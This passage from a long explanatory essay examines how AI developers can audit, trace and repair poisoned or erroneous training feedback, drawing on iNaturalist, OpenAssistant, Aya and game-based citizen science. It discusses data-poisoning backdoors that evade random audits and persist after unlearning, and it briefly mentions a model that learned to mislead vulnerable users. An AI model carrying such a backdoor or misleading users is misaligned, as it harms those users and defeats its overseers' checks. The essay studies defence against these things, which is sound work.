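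Counting accounts equally makes Sybil attacks easier, so it requires limits on how many accounts one person can open and how often each can vote. Gold-standard items can still help if they test attention rather than taste. For example, a rater who prefers gibberish to a sensible answer probably isn't reading, whether they like short answers or long ones.

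## Auditing accepted data and undoing damage

Some wrong contributions pass every check and win every vote. To estimate how many, a platform can run an audit, an independent check of a sample of the data it has already accepted. *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (Loarie, 2026) reports that iNaturalist retrains its image-recognition model every month or two. A wrong label can therefore soon affect the names the site suggests to everyone, which gives iNaturalist a practical reason to run audits.

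### iNaturalist's accuracy experiments

In January 2024, iNaturalist drew 1,000 records at random from its database and asked experienced users to identify them again. To qualify to review a species or larger group, a user needed at least three "improving" identifications of it, in which the user was the first to suggest the name and the community later agreed. iNaturalist tried to assign each record to at least five qualified users and gave them two weeks. Of the 1,232 people it selected, 887 took part. They reviewed 96% of the sample, with an average of four reviews per record.

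Suppose a record is labeled "painted lady", a species of butterfly. The record counted as correct if validators gave the same name or a more precise one, and as incorrect if they named a different species or said the photograph couldn't rule out a similar one. It counted as uncertain if validators could only say that it was a butterfly but didn't dispute the species, if they contradicted one another, or if nobody reviewed it.

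iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* gives the first results. Among Research Grade records, 95% were correct, 3% uncertain and 2% incorrect. Of the 13 incorrect records, eight had the wrong name, three had a more precise name than the photograph justified, and two combined photographs of different organisms. iNaturalist estimated that about 350,000 records in the whole database had this last fault, and gave users a new way to flag them.

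In the second round (February 2024), 97% of Research Grade records were correct, compared with 79% of those that still needed identification. iNaturalist (2024) then increased the sample to 10,000 and found 95% of Research Grade records correct. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) also reports 95% for the fourth round.

In December 2025, a fifth round found 91% of records correct, 1% incorrect and 8% uncertain. The uncertain records were mainly due to no qualified validator reviewing them in time, and iNaturalist had contacted about 1,000 fewer people than before. It considers many of these records almost certainly correct. Records without a willing reviewer may well be harder than average, but even if only three-quarters of the uncertain ones were right, overall accuracy would be 97%.

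These averages mostly describe common, easily recognized species, such as mallards and monarch butterflies. The table shows how much accuracy varies between groups. It also shows that a general audit reveals little about rare species.

| Research Grade records | Number reviewed | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups, first two rounds | 1,109 | 96% | 94–97% |
| Fungi, first two rounds | 19 | 95% | 74–100% |
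| Rare African insects, first two rounds | 5 | 60% | 15–95% |
| Common European fungi, third round | not stated | 81% | 68–91% |
| Rare North American insects, all rounds to 2025 | 74 | 76% | 64–85% |

Uncertain records lower these percentages too, so part of the shortfall may come from missing reviews instead of wrong names.

A sixth round followed in 2026, again with 10,000 records. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a thread on iNaturalist's forum, users noticed that recent records had more incorrect and uncertain names than older ones. The likeliest explanation they offered is that the community has had longer to correct older records. If so, a system that trains on its newest data is using the labels people have checked least.

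### Whether the validators are right

In its experiments, iNaturalist assumes that validators don't make mistakes. In the first two rounds, validators who looked at the same record contradicted one another 1.6% and 1.2% of the time, which iNaturalist takes as a sign that their errors are rare. It also argues that such errors could lower the accuracy estimate as easily as raise it.

That argument holds for random mistakes, but not when validators defer to others. Validators could see the existing name and one another's answers, and someone who is unsure may just agree. If 90% of records were correct and validators approved half of the wrong names because they trusted whoever suggested them, measured accuracy would be 95%. Extra reviewers wouldn't help if they followed the first.

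iNaturalist had tried a blind design in 2017. Loarie (2017), in *obs jakob and wouter have ID'd*, a discussion on the site's mailing list, proposed a tool that hid the community's opinions from taxonomic experts. iNaturalist's *Identification quality experiment update* reports that 92% of the sampled records matched the expert's answer, based on more than 3,000 expert identifications. The nearest figure from January 2024 is 90%, for Research Grade records and those still needing identification combined. The blind figure is thus no lower, which suggests that deference didn't greatly inflate the later one. But the samples were seven years apart, and the experts in 2017 chose to take part.

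Blind review can also cause errors. One participant in 2017 reported making more mistakes than usual because notes about habitat or scent were hidden. iNaturalist's earlier *Identification quality experiment update* describes another participant, who withdrew an identification after learning that the previous identifier had examined the specimen itself. The change was sensible, but it shows how much a name can influence a reviewer. The best compromise is probably to show validators all the evidence but hide earlier answers until they have given their own.

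The test for choosing validators is also weak. Loarie acknowledged that someone who labelled 1,000 unknown records "honey bee" could qualify by getting three right. Because community agreement decides who qualifies, people who share a mistake can qualify as validators. In *Add geographical boundaries for accuracy experiments (Experiment 0.6)*, a user from Tasmania explains that some genera have only a few species there, so local users look like experts on plants and animals that are much harder to tell apart on the Australian mainland. A platform could test its validators with gold-standard items from the relevant region.

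Some records are impossible to check. *A Method for Conveying Confidence in iNaturalist Observations* examined 957 records of marine species that were introduced or of uncertain origin. It could not score 37.4% of them, because the photographs or recordings were poor or because identifying the species requires molecular analysis. A reviewer of chatbot feedback has the same difficulty when a user complains about a medical answer but never fully described the symptoms.

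### What a random audit can find

A random audit is good at measuring common errors. If a sample of n items has a share p of correct ones, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.95 and n = 1,000, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points, whether the database holds a million items or a billion. This margin doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes.

A random audit is bad at finding rare poison. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 items among a million, the number of documents that was enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none of them is

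(1 − 250/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.78

The developer would need to review about 12,000 items to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned item. Scoring each marine record took 1.5 minutes on average, and at that rate the review would take 300 hours. If reviewers recognized only half of the poisoned items, they would need to review twice as many items in total.

Even when a random sample of n items contains no bad ones, the true share of bad items could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 1,000 items is therefore compatible with about 3,000 bad ones in a million, twelve times as many as the attacker planted.

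### Auditing by topic, contributor and burst

Attackers usually concentrate on one subject, so an auditor can sample one subject at a time. If the 250 poisoned items all concern one company, and the database has 5,000 items about that company, they make up 5% of those items. A random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned item. An auditor who doesn't know which company the attacker chose can sample each company separately, but doing this for 200 companies would again take 12,000 reviews. It therefore helps to start with subjects where a false answer would be profitable or dangerous.

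A sudden increase in contributions on one subject is another good place to look, even if every item passed the checks when it arrived. So are records that are unlikely for their location. iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* introduced a tool that lists such records. One user judged that 18 of the 20 most unusual records in Alaska were probably errors and two might be interesting discoveries. This was one person's quick look, but the error rate is far above the 1% or 2% found in random samples of Research Grade records.

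Contributors' past accuracy can also guide an audit. In the 2017 study, Loarie modelled how likely a record was to be correct from its identifiers' earlier successes and failures with the same kind of organism. The estimate was 99% for a group with 200 successes and no failures, 96% for people with no history, and 62% for a group with ten successes and ten failures. An auditor would learn most from checking the last group. But a patient attacker would have a good history, so some reviews should cover trusted accounts. Once an auditor finds one poisoned item, the obvious next step is to check everything else from that account and from accounts that behaved like it.

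Targeted audits can improve data as well as measure its quality. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* describes an expert review of plant records from Western Australia, which still lacks a complete guide to its flora. The experts produced more than 5,000 new Research Grade identifications and narrowed over 2,400 vague identifications to a species.

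To estimate the overall error rate from a targeted audit, reviewers need to weight each group's error rate by its share of the data. Suppose they find 50 errors among 500 items from a suspicious group of 10,000, and 10 errors among 500 items from the other 990,000. The weighted estimate is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.1%. Pooling the samples would give 6%, because half of the sampled items came from the suspicious group.

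### Tracing a bad answer to its training data

Sometimes a developer discovers the damage first, for example when a model recommends insecure code, and has to work backwards to the data. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had been missing. The score for a training example z and an unwanted output q is

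influence = (1/n) × g_q · H⁻¹g_z

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient g_z lists how the model's error on z would change if each weight increased slightly, and g_q does the same for the error in predicting q. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z also made q more likely. The matrix H corrects for some weights being easier to move than others. A positive score predicts that the unwanted output would have been less likely without z.

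For a model with eight billion weights, H would have more than 10^19 entries, so researchers use approximations. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tested one on a reward model based on Llama-3-8B. The experimenters reversed some preference labels to favour long or sycophantic answers. Influence scores detected the altered labels better than every other method tested. The method required a carefully designed set of unbiased comparisons, which a developer would have to get from a source other than ordinary users.

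A search for the training examples behind a single bad answer can turn up examples that merely use similar words. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) instead start the search from a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept. They tested this on real data from the later stages of training, and on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. Simple approximations based on linear probes, small classifiers that read the model's activity, performed about as well as ordinary influence functions and were more than ten times faster.

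*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts one version of a model towards a given output and another away from it, then compares how well the two predict the training data. This avoids calculating a gradient for every training example. The results agreed strongly with those from models retrained from scratch.

Other recent results are less encouraging. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but some lacked the property under investigation. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), studies of large language models have found that influence scores can correspond only weakly to the effect of actually removing or reweighting the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one family of methods may give an incomplete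 view, and that a dishonest party could pick whichever method supports its claim.

Another problem with blaming the most influential data is that honest contributors may have supplied it. In Clarke and colleagues' number experiment, the model answered in German only after training on both the poisoned and the clean lists. Removing either set would have prevented the behaviour, so a method that measures the effect of removal could flag the clean lists.

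Influence scores are therefore better for deciding which items to review than for punishing users. The strongest check is to retrain the model without the suspect items, see whether the behaviour disappears, and compare the result with removing the same number of items at random. This can take a lot of computing time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checking attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours, or nearly eight months on one GPU.

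### Corrected records and uncorrected models

The name on an iNaturalist record changes if new identifications change the consensus. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues explain in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data* that the site sends corrections every week to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a database that researchers use. A researcher who downloaded the data before a correction still has the old name, but can download the data again and repeat the analysis.

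A trained model keeps what it learned from a record even after somebody corrects or deletes that record. The version of iNaturalist's model released on January 7, 2026 used data exported on November 16, 2025, so a correction made on November 17 had to wait for a later version. Later versions can include the correction because iNaturalist starts each new model from an updated export. A continuously learning system that starts each round from its latest checkpoint carries old errors forward, unless later training happens to reverse them.

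### Restoring an old checkpoint

The quickest repair is to put back a version of the model from before the damage, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

It is hard to know how far back to roll a poisoned model. Suppose an attacker starts contributing on March 1 and the developer notices on March 31. If the developer updates the model every five hours, it has made about 144 updates in that time. If it restores only the previous day's checkpoint, most of the poison remains. If it returns to the end of February, it also loses everything useful that the model learned in March.

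Saved checkpoints can help date the damage. The developer tests the checkpoint halfway through the period, then the one halfway through whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 144 updates, eight tests are enough to find the one at which the bad behaviour appeared. This works if the behaviour persists once it has appeared and the test can provoke it. A model with a hidden backdoor would pass every test that lacks the trigger, and a gradual change might become visible only weeks after the first poisoned item.

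### Retraining without the suspect data

To keep the useful part of March's training, the developer can return to the February checkpoint and repeat the month's training without the suspect data. If the developer has found all the poison, the new model won't be trained on it, but if some was missed, the attack may still work. Removing three-quarters of 1,000 planted items, for example, would leave 250. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes more generally that a retrained model is not a gold standard when unidentified bad data remains.

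Repeating the training also brings back the indirect effects of the poison. By mid-March, users were rating answers from an already damaged model, and even honest ratings helped to reinforce whatever it wrote. A careful developer would therefore also leave out honest feedback on affected answers. The rest of the month's feedback is less useful than it was the first time, because it concerns answers from checkpoints that the new model will never pass through.

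### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training items by adjusting the finished model, which takes much less computation than retraining it. One simple method trains the model to do worse on those items while continuing to train it on good data to preserve its other abilities.

In 2024, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether unlearning could remove the effects of poisoned data. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that they trained models on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, applied leading unlearning methods to the poisoned part, and compared the results with models trained only on the clean data. Backdoor behaviour persisted after unlearning but was absent from the comparison models. According to *Position* (2026), existing methods often failed across several kinds of attack and several model designs.

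*Position* also explains why poison is a demanding test of unlearning. Poisoned examples teach an indirect behaviour, such as misclassifying an image that contains a trigger, and a model can keep that behaviour after it stops reproducing the examples. When the aim is to stop a model from reciting a private letter, by contrast, unlearning may appear to have worked once the model no longer produces the text.

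Later studies found some successes but no general remedy. *MUBox* (2025) tested a range of methods on small image classifiers and found that their success depended heavily on the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the classifier's accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images but not when removing 5,000. These tests assumed that the owner already knew which images were poisoned. In practice an audit will miss some, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* reports that existing methods quickly get worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of the bad data. *The Unseen Threat* found that an unlearned model could still be distinguished from a retrained one even when all the data was clean.

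Given this evidence, a developer that finds serious poisoning should restore an old checkpoint and retrain from it. Unlearning is at most a temporary measure. After either repair, the developer needs to test for the bad behaviour itself, using the trigger if it is known, because general accuracy may hardly change. It should test again after some further training, since Sanderson and colleagues showed that a backdoor can become inactive and later return.

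### What the developer has to record

Each repair depends on provenance, the record of who contributed an item, when, and what the developer did with it.

| Repair | What the model loses | What the developer must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a checkpoint | Everything it learned afterwards | Old checkpoints, and the date when each item first entered training |
| Retraining | What it learned from the items left out | An old checkpoint, the later training data in order, the training settings, and a code for each contributor |
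| Unlearning | Possibly some useful abilities, while effects of the poison may remain | The suspect items, and usually some good data |

For feedback on answers, the developer also needs to know which checkpoint produced each answer. Otherwise it can't tell which ratings came from users of the damaged model.

Auditing accepted data requires earlier versions of each item, because later corrections can hide past disagreements. In 2017, Loarie counted two contradictions among 3,598 iNaturalist records that the same two skilled users had both identified. One of the users replied that there had been more than ten, but that later corrections had hidden most of them. For the blind study, iNaturalist therefore saved the state of each record before the expert reviewed it. Callaghan and colleagues likewise advise researchers to record the download date, the filters they used and the number of each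 observation. They add that iNaturalist doesn't keep old versions of its species classification, so anyone who may need one has to save it at the time.

### Provenance and privacy

This record-keeping conflicts with anonymizing data. Stripping every user identifier from chats, as Anthropic does before using them, protects people if their conversations leak or reach the wrong employee. But if an auditor then finds one poisoned item from an account that supplied 40, nothing links it to the other 39, so the auditor has to find them by their content.

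As a compromise, the developer can replace each user ID with a code computed with a secret key. All items from one account have the same code, so auditors can group them without knowing whose they are. A separate team can hold the key and destroy it after a fixed period. This is weaker than full anonymity, because the text of a conversation may reveal who wrote it, and a long series of linked conversations reveals more than a single one. The codes also don't connect an attacker's different accounts. To connect them, the developer would need coded versions of details such as internet addresses, which makes the stored data more sensitive.

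iNaturalist protects locations by giving different people different levels of access. For a record with an obscured location, the public sees a random point within a cell that covers about 500 square kilometres at the equator. Observers can let people or projects they trust see the true coordinates. The protection sometimes gets in the way of checking. In the fourth accuracy experiment, one validator could not identify a record to species because its location was private. An AI developer could similarly give a few auditors access to full conversations while its training staff see only coded extracts, though users would have to trust those auditors.

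Deletion is harder to reconcile with auditing. A user who deletes a chat can reasonably expect the company not to keep a copy for repairing models. But an attacker can delete a chat after a training run has used it, which removes the evidence without undoing the chat's effect on the model. The developer could keep a record that an item from a particular coded account was used in a particular run, without keeping the text. That would be enough to choose a checkpoint from before the run, and retraining from there would automatically leave out the deleted item. Unlearning would usually be impossible because the developer would no longer have the text to be unlearned.

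## Which citizen-science methods transfer to AI training

An auditor can open any public iNaturalist record but needs permission to read most AI chats. Differences like this determine which methods an AI developer can borrow from volunteer platforms. In *Leveraging the collaborative power of AI and citizen science for sustainable development*, Fraisl, See and colleagues (2024) note that citizen-science projects have adopted AI, for instance to identify species, while AI developers have made little use of citizen science.

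### What the volunteer methods depend on

The most basic condition for a citizen-science method to transfer to AI training is that the contributions concern facts somebody can check. For example, having a specialist settle disputes works for identifying a plant's species but not for judging whether a chatbot's condolence letter was warm enough.

Most ways of combining answers also need several people to judge the same item. In a Zooniverse project on galaxies that emit radio waves, over 2,500 volunteers made 97,000 classifications, or about 16 per object if spread evenly across the 6,230 objects in the first phase. In *Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU*, Vardoulaki, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that the volunteers' collective accuracy approaches that of expert consensus once enough of them have classified an object independently. The result is preliminary, and they don't say how many volunteers are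 enough.

Contributors need to work independently because people who copy one another or the same software also copy mistakes. Weighting contributors by skill requires accounts that last long enough to build a history. Reviewers need a record they can inspect, such as a photograph or field notes.

Citizen-science methods work best when contributors have little to gain from cheating. Someone who mislabels a galaxy gets nothing for it, so most errors are honest and many cancel out. A company would have a reason to keep submitting misleading data if doing so could get a chatbot to recommend its product.

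| Method | Conditions it needs | Where AI training meets them |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility filters | Reliable expectations, and someone to review the exceptions | Code that has to run, and facts that rarely change |
| Expert review | A record that experts can inspect, and a fact they can check | Code and factual corrections, at a cost; private chats only with permission |
| Consensus | Several independent people judging the same item | Projects that give several raters the same answer; corrections grouped by claim |
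| Contributor weights | Lasting identities, many answers per person, and a right answer | Regular users of coding tools, and paid raters of factual answers |
| Gold-standard items | Known answers that contributors can't recognize as tests | Paid or volunteer raters, but seldom ordinary chats |
| Effort records | Software that also logs the cases nobody reported | Almost everywhere, within users' privacy settings |
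| Random audits | A full list of accepted items, and reviewers who can judge them | Code and facts; only some aspects of personal advice |

Effort records transfer most easily, because software can log when a user reads an answer without rating it, and nobody has to judge the answer. Gold-standard items are much harder to use. To test ordinary users, a chatbot would have to give some of them answers the developer knows are wrong, which would be irresponsible if the question were about a drug dose. A safer test would be to show users two acceptable answers, only one of which follows a checkable instruction, such as a limit of 100 words.

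### Code assistance

Code comes closest to a wildlife photograph, because a developer can check it by running it. As an invented example, suppose that 70% of the edits programmers keep are correct, and that 90% of correct edits and 40% of faulty ones are still in the file a week later. Then 84% of the surviving edits are correct. If a separate set of tests passes 95% of correct edits and 20% of faulty ones, and the two checks make their mistakes independently, then 96% of the edits that survive and pass are correct. That leaves 62% of the original edits to train on.

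Neither check would detect a missing security step, so the developer also needs a security scan, as well as a limit on how many examples one account can supply. An edit's survival is also weak evidence if nobody used the code. An edit can last a year in an abandoned project, just as a bird can go unreported in a wood that nobody visits. The equivalent of eBird's effort data would be a record of whether and how often the program ran after the edit.

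Programmers rarely edit the same file, but many use the same software libraries. If hundreds of them independently replace the same outdated command with its successor, the AI developer has something close to a consensus label. The developer can also give more weight to programmers whose earlier edits passed independent tests, preferably with a separate weight for each programming language.

Much commercial code is confidential, so reviewers can't inspect it. The editor could instead run the tests on the programmer's own computer and send back only the result. A dishonest user could fake the result, so this method suits customers whom the developer has other reasons to trust.

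### Factual answers

A user who corrects a chatbot's claim about a tax threshold is probably the only person who saw that exact answer, but thousands of others may have asked about the same threshold. A developer who groups feedback by claim instead of by conversation can get several people's judgements of the same fact. The grouping has to be precise, because mixing up this year's threshold with last year's would make two correct users appear to disagree.

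Grouping corrections by claim also reduces checking time. At five minutes each, 10,000 corrections would take 833 hours to check. If they concern only 2,000 different claims, checking each claim once would take 167 hours. The developer can then reuse the verified answers as gold-standard items for raters and as test questions for new checkpoints. Each answer needs a review date, since facts such as thresholds may change from one month to the next.

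The number of people who report an error is a good way to decide what to check first, but it is weak evidence that the report is correct. Few honest users know anything about an obscure company, so an attacker with a dozen accounts could easily outnumber them. On such subjects, the developer needs a source that users can't influence, such as an official register.

Reviewers may also lack local knowledge. Fraisl and colleagues describe an algorithm, developed in Europe, that can identify plastic litter in drone images of Ghana's coast. People in Ghana buy drinking water in small plastic sachets, which are uncommon in Europe, and the algorithm won't recognize them without local training data. A European fact-checker might likewise reject a correct answer about Ghana as implausible. eBird avoids some of these mistakes by choosing reviewers who know the region.

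### Personal advice and open conversation

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether to quit a steady job to care for a parent. The conversation is unique and private, and sensible people would disagree about the answer. Combining raters' votes would only show which choice was more popular among them.

A reviewer can still check whether the chatbot got the law on carers' leave wrong, ignored the user's debts or claimed to have booked an appointment that it hadn't. The developer can use expert review and gold-standard items for these parts of the answer, and leave the decision out of the reward.

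A developer could also ask people to donate conversations for research and have several raters judge each one. If three of five raters found an answer cold and two did not, the developer would learn that people's reactions differ. Training only on the majority rating would discard that information.

A developer could ask users a month later whether the model's advice had helped, which can capture regret that a thumbs-up misses. No single user knows how things would have turned out with different advice, but the developer can randomly assign users to two versions of the model and compare how often each group regrets following the advice. Users who reply may differ from those who don't, so their answers can have the same selection bias as ratings. An average can also hide severe harm to a few people, such as the vulnerable 2% whom Williams and colleagues' model learned to mislead.

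### Volunteers who wrote chatbot training data

Some AI projects have recreated the conditions of citizen science by building their own platforms. In OpenAssistant, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of conversations between a user and an assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset, which has 161,443 messages in 35 languages. People wrote all but 8,576 of them. Volunteers also gave 461,292 quality ratings and ranked replies to the same message.

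The platform showed the same message to several people so that it could use their consensus. The software automatically removed messages that several volunteers had flagged as spam, and sent possible hate speech and personal information to moderators. It withheld many of a contributor's points until others had judged the work. Contributors earned extra points for replies that others ranked highly and could lose points for spam. Moderators could investigate an account's whole record using a "Trollboard", which ranked accounts by the reports and negative labels they had received.

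Kilcher and colleagues tested the moderation with Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity. In a sample of 74,781 messages, the 3,422 deleted ones had an average obscenity score of 1.97%, compared with 0.57% for the rest. The score for deleted messages is low partly because deleting a message also deleted all its replies, however harmless. The comparison shows that moderation removed some offensive text, but not whether the remaining answers were true.

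Kilcher and colleagues also trained models on the data and report consistent improvements over the original models. Falcon-40B, an open model, improved from 72.3 to 74.0 on a set of standard language tests after training on only the top-ranked conversations. But their results show no gain for the smaller Pythia-12B, which scored 60.33 before training and 60.28 after.

The volunteers were far from representative. According to Kilcher and colleagues, 89.1% were men, the median age was 26, and a few very active people wrote much of the data. Peer review can't correct for this if the reviewers come from the same group.

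The Aya project tried to reach a wider range of people. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered, and that the dataset contains 204,114 prompts with answers in 65 languages. Contributors wrote examples, other speakers of the language edited them, and another group rated the edits. Each contributor had a public quality score based on other people's ratings.

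Reviewers gave a thumbs-up to about 81% of Aya's original examples, compared with about 50% for xP3, an older collection made largely by fitting existing English datasets into templates. This is good evidence that speakers preferred the new examples, but it doesn't show that those examples were accurate. Longer examples tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.27), and the project encouraged contributors to expand short answers. Answers became noticeably longer after the project introduced the quality score. A model trained on such data could learn to treat longer answers as better.

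Aya also had too few people in some languages to check one another's work. One person supplied all the Zulu contributions and another all the Sindhi ones, and in 12 languages the five most active people wrote everything. Consensus is therefore hardest to get in the languages with the least training data. One person, who made 3,684 contributions in three languages, had misunderstood the task and submitted pieces of text followed by their continuations instead of questions and answers. Reviewing each person's first few contributions would catch such a mistake early.

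Mozilla's Common Voice uses peer review to check speech recordings. Volunteers record themselves reading sentences, and others vote on whether each recording matches the text. The written sentence gives voters a shared standard, which reviewers of an open-ended chatbot answer don't have.

### Science inside video games

Borderlands Science is a puzzle inside the commercial shooting game Borderlands 3. More than four million players have tried it. They align genetic sequences from gut bacteria by inserting gaps into columns of coloured bricks so that matching colours line up. Sarrazin-Gendron, Ghasemloo Gheidari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving microbial phylogeny with citizen science within a mass-market video game* how the game keeps the data usable even though many players may not care about bacteria.

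A simple program first solves each puzzle, and players must beat its score before they can move on. The researchers collected an average of 43 solutions per puzzle and discarded about two-thirds of them, removing those that scored too far below the best solution or differed too much from the players' consensus. They did not need to identify experts. Removing the most active 10% of players reduced the quality measures by only 14% compared with removing the same amount of data at random. By contrast, a small group of dedicated players did most of the work in the Facebook game Fraxinus, according to *Lessons from Fraxinus, a crowd-sourced citizen science game in genomics*.

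There was no definitive alignment to compare the results with, so Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues used the sequences to build a family tree of the bacteria. On one measure of distance from an established reference tree, theirs scored 52.2, while the best result from standard software was 73.4 (lower is better). This comparison favours the game, because the researchers had used tree measures to tune their alignment. In a separate test of how well the tree distinguished people with different diets, habits and illnesses, the game's results were more statistically significant than the reference method's for 13 variables and less significant for 10, so its advantage there was small.

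An AI developer could use the minimum score for tasks that a program can partly check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. But it could seldom afford 43 attempts at each task unless people enjoyed the work enough to do it unpaid.

Project Discovery, a similar activity inside the space game EVE Online, has drawn more than 1.9 million participants and nearly a billion classifications, according to the game's *The First Decade of Project Discovery* (2026). In its first phase, players identified where proteins appeared in images of human cells. SciLifeLab's *Online gamers and artificial intelligence to improve image classification* reports that an AI tool beat the players on common patterns, but the players were better at recognizing rare and new ones. This supports giving human reviewers the unusual cases and leaving routine ones to software.

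Since 2020, EVE Online players have outlined groups of cells in data from blood samples. Tran, in *EVE Online Gamers Tackle Flow Cytometry Data in Space*, reports that more than 900,000 people have taken part and that their work has helped train an algorithm to do the same job. Experts often disagree about where to draw the outlines, so the task has no firm ground truth. A press release from TriplePoint PR states that 27% of the data examined met the level of consensus experts require. If a chatbot developer were equally strict, it might also have to discard most of its data.

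Players receive rewards inside the game, but rewards can also lower quality. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that payment can weaken people's interest in a task and encourage shortcuts. It cites a 1973 experiment in which young children who liked drawing and were promised a reward for it later spent less time drawing by choice. Their rewarded drawings were also rated slightly lower than other children's. Preschool drawing is very different from reviewing code, but a developer that paid users for every rating would probably get many careless ones. Delaying the reward until others have judged the work, as OpenAssistant did, reduces that risk.

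### Feedback as a public resource

Companies keep most feedback on chatbots to themselves, so outsiders can't inspect it. *The Future of Open Human Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes an open alternative that draws on citizen science, open-source software and peer production, in which volunteers build a shared resource such as Wikipedia. People who give feedback to a specialized model would get a better model in return, and their feedback would also go into a common pool that anyone could use for training.

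*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes ShareLM, a browser extension that records the user's chats on several websites and lets the user rate them. It waits 24 hours before uploading a chat, so the user can delete it first. A program then tries to remove names and addresses, and the researchers check each release by hand before publishing it.

Unlike company logs, public data lets independent researchers look for duplicates, suspicious accounts and neglected languages, and repeat one another's analyses. It also gives companies with small budgets data that they couldn't collect themselves.

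Openness alone doesn't attract contributors. The ShareLM collection had over 2.3 million conversations in 2024, but these included large existing datasets. Its extension for sharing chats had few users, although the ten people who tested it liked it and rated its installation 4.8 out of 5 on average. Two earlier projects for sharing ChatGPT conversations had already shut down. People who install such an extension are also likely to be unusually interested in AI, and they may delete their most personal chats, which would add to the selection bias.

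Attackers benefit from openness too. ShareLM gives each installation a random ID and requires no login, which protects privacy but makes it easy to create many identities. An attacker can also study the public data to find subjects with few honest contributions. If somebody later regrets sharing a conversation, the researchers can remove it from future releases but not from copies others downloaded. An open pool would therefore need stronger checks on accounts before anyone trained on it automatically. It is already useful for research and finding faults, where a few false contributions do less damage.

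### Contributions written by AI

Consensus depends on contributors thinking for themselves, but many now ask a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site for paid research, admitted using one for open-ended questions.

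Their own survey ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Of 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen AI-generated responses. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported this more often (60%), which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed it. The survey probably overrepresents people who were worried about AI-generated responses. Nine of its 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

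The researchers who noticed AI-written answers relied mostly on a recognizable style or unusually fast completion. Both signs can mislead, since some people write in a formulaic way and others work quickly. Only five of the 44 used automatic detectors, which Velutharambath and colleagues consider unreliable. More than half of the 44 excluded suspect answers, while 13.6% kept at least some without special treatment. Blocking copy and paste or showing questions as images can discourage AI use but not eliminate it.

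Consensus is less reliable when contributors copy answers from the same chatbot. Suppose that people working alone and a chatbot each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If everyone works independently, a majority vote of three people is wrong about 10% of the time, and a vote of 15 only 0.4% of the time. If each person instead has a 34% chance of copying the chatbot, the error rates are 13% for three people and 8% for 15. Adding people helps much less because everyone who copies the chatbot makes the same mistakes.

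If more than 37.5% of people copy, fewer than half will answer correctly whenever the chatbot is wrong, and a larger crowd will then only make the wrong answer more certain. (The surveys measured writing rather than voting, so 34% is only an illustration.)

Biodiversity platforms already have a similar problem with users who copy suggestions from the platforms' own software. A birdwatcher could now also have a chatbot write convincing field notes for a sighting that never happened, so reviewers have reason to give more weight to evidence that is harder to invent, such as an original photograph file or a second observer's report.

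Contributions made with AI help can still be useful. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, about half of those who answered the question considered AI use acceptable in some circumstances, such as correcting grammar or looking up facts, while 11.7% ruled it out. A non-native speaker who uses a chatbot to phrase a complaint about a wrong translation is still supplying useful knowledge. But when people are giving personal opinions, the same help can replace their view with the chatbot's. Asking contributors how they used AI and recording the answer is better than banning it, which encourages them to hide it.

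### Training on feedback directly or using it to find faults

A developer can train directly on what users submit, or it can treat submissions only as reports of possible faults and have trusted staff investigate them and write the training examples.

Training directly on users' feedback is faster and cheaper than relying on staff. Cursor turns users' reactions into several new checkpoints a day, which no team of reviewers could match. Users also know things that staff don't. A company may have no employees who speak Sindhi, and an employee who doesn't know what a user wanted may mistake a good answer for a bad one. If staff write all the examples, the preferences of a few hundred people will influence the answers that millions receive.

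Using feedback only to find faults makes most sense where attackers are a concern. Hillel and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned items to make a model favour false financial news. At 30 seconds each, staff could have reviewed them in 50 minutes, and a check against a reliable source would have exposed the falsehood. Limiting feedback to this role also reduces the harm from selection bias.

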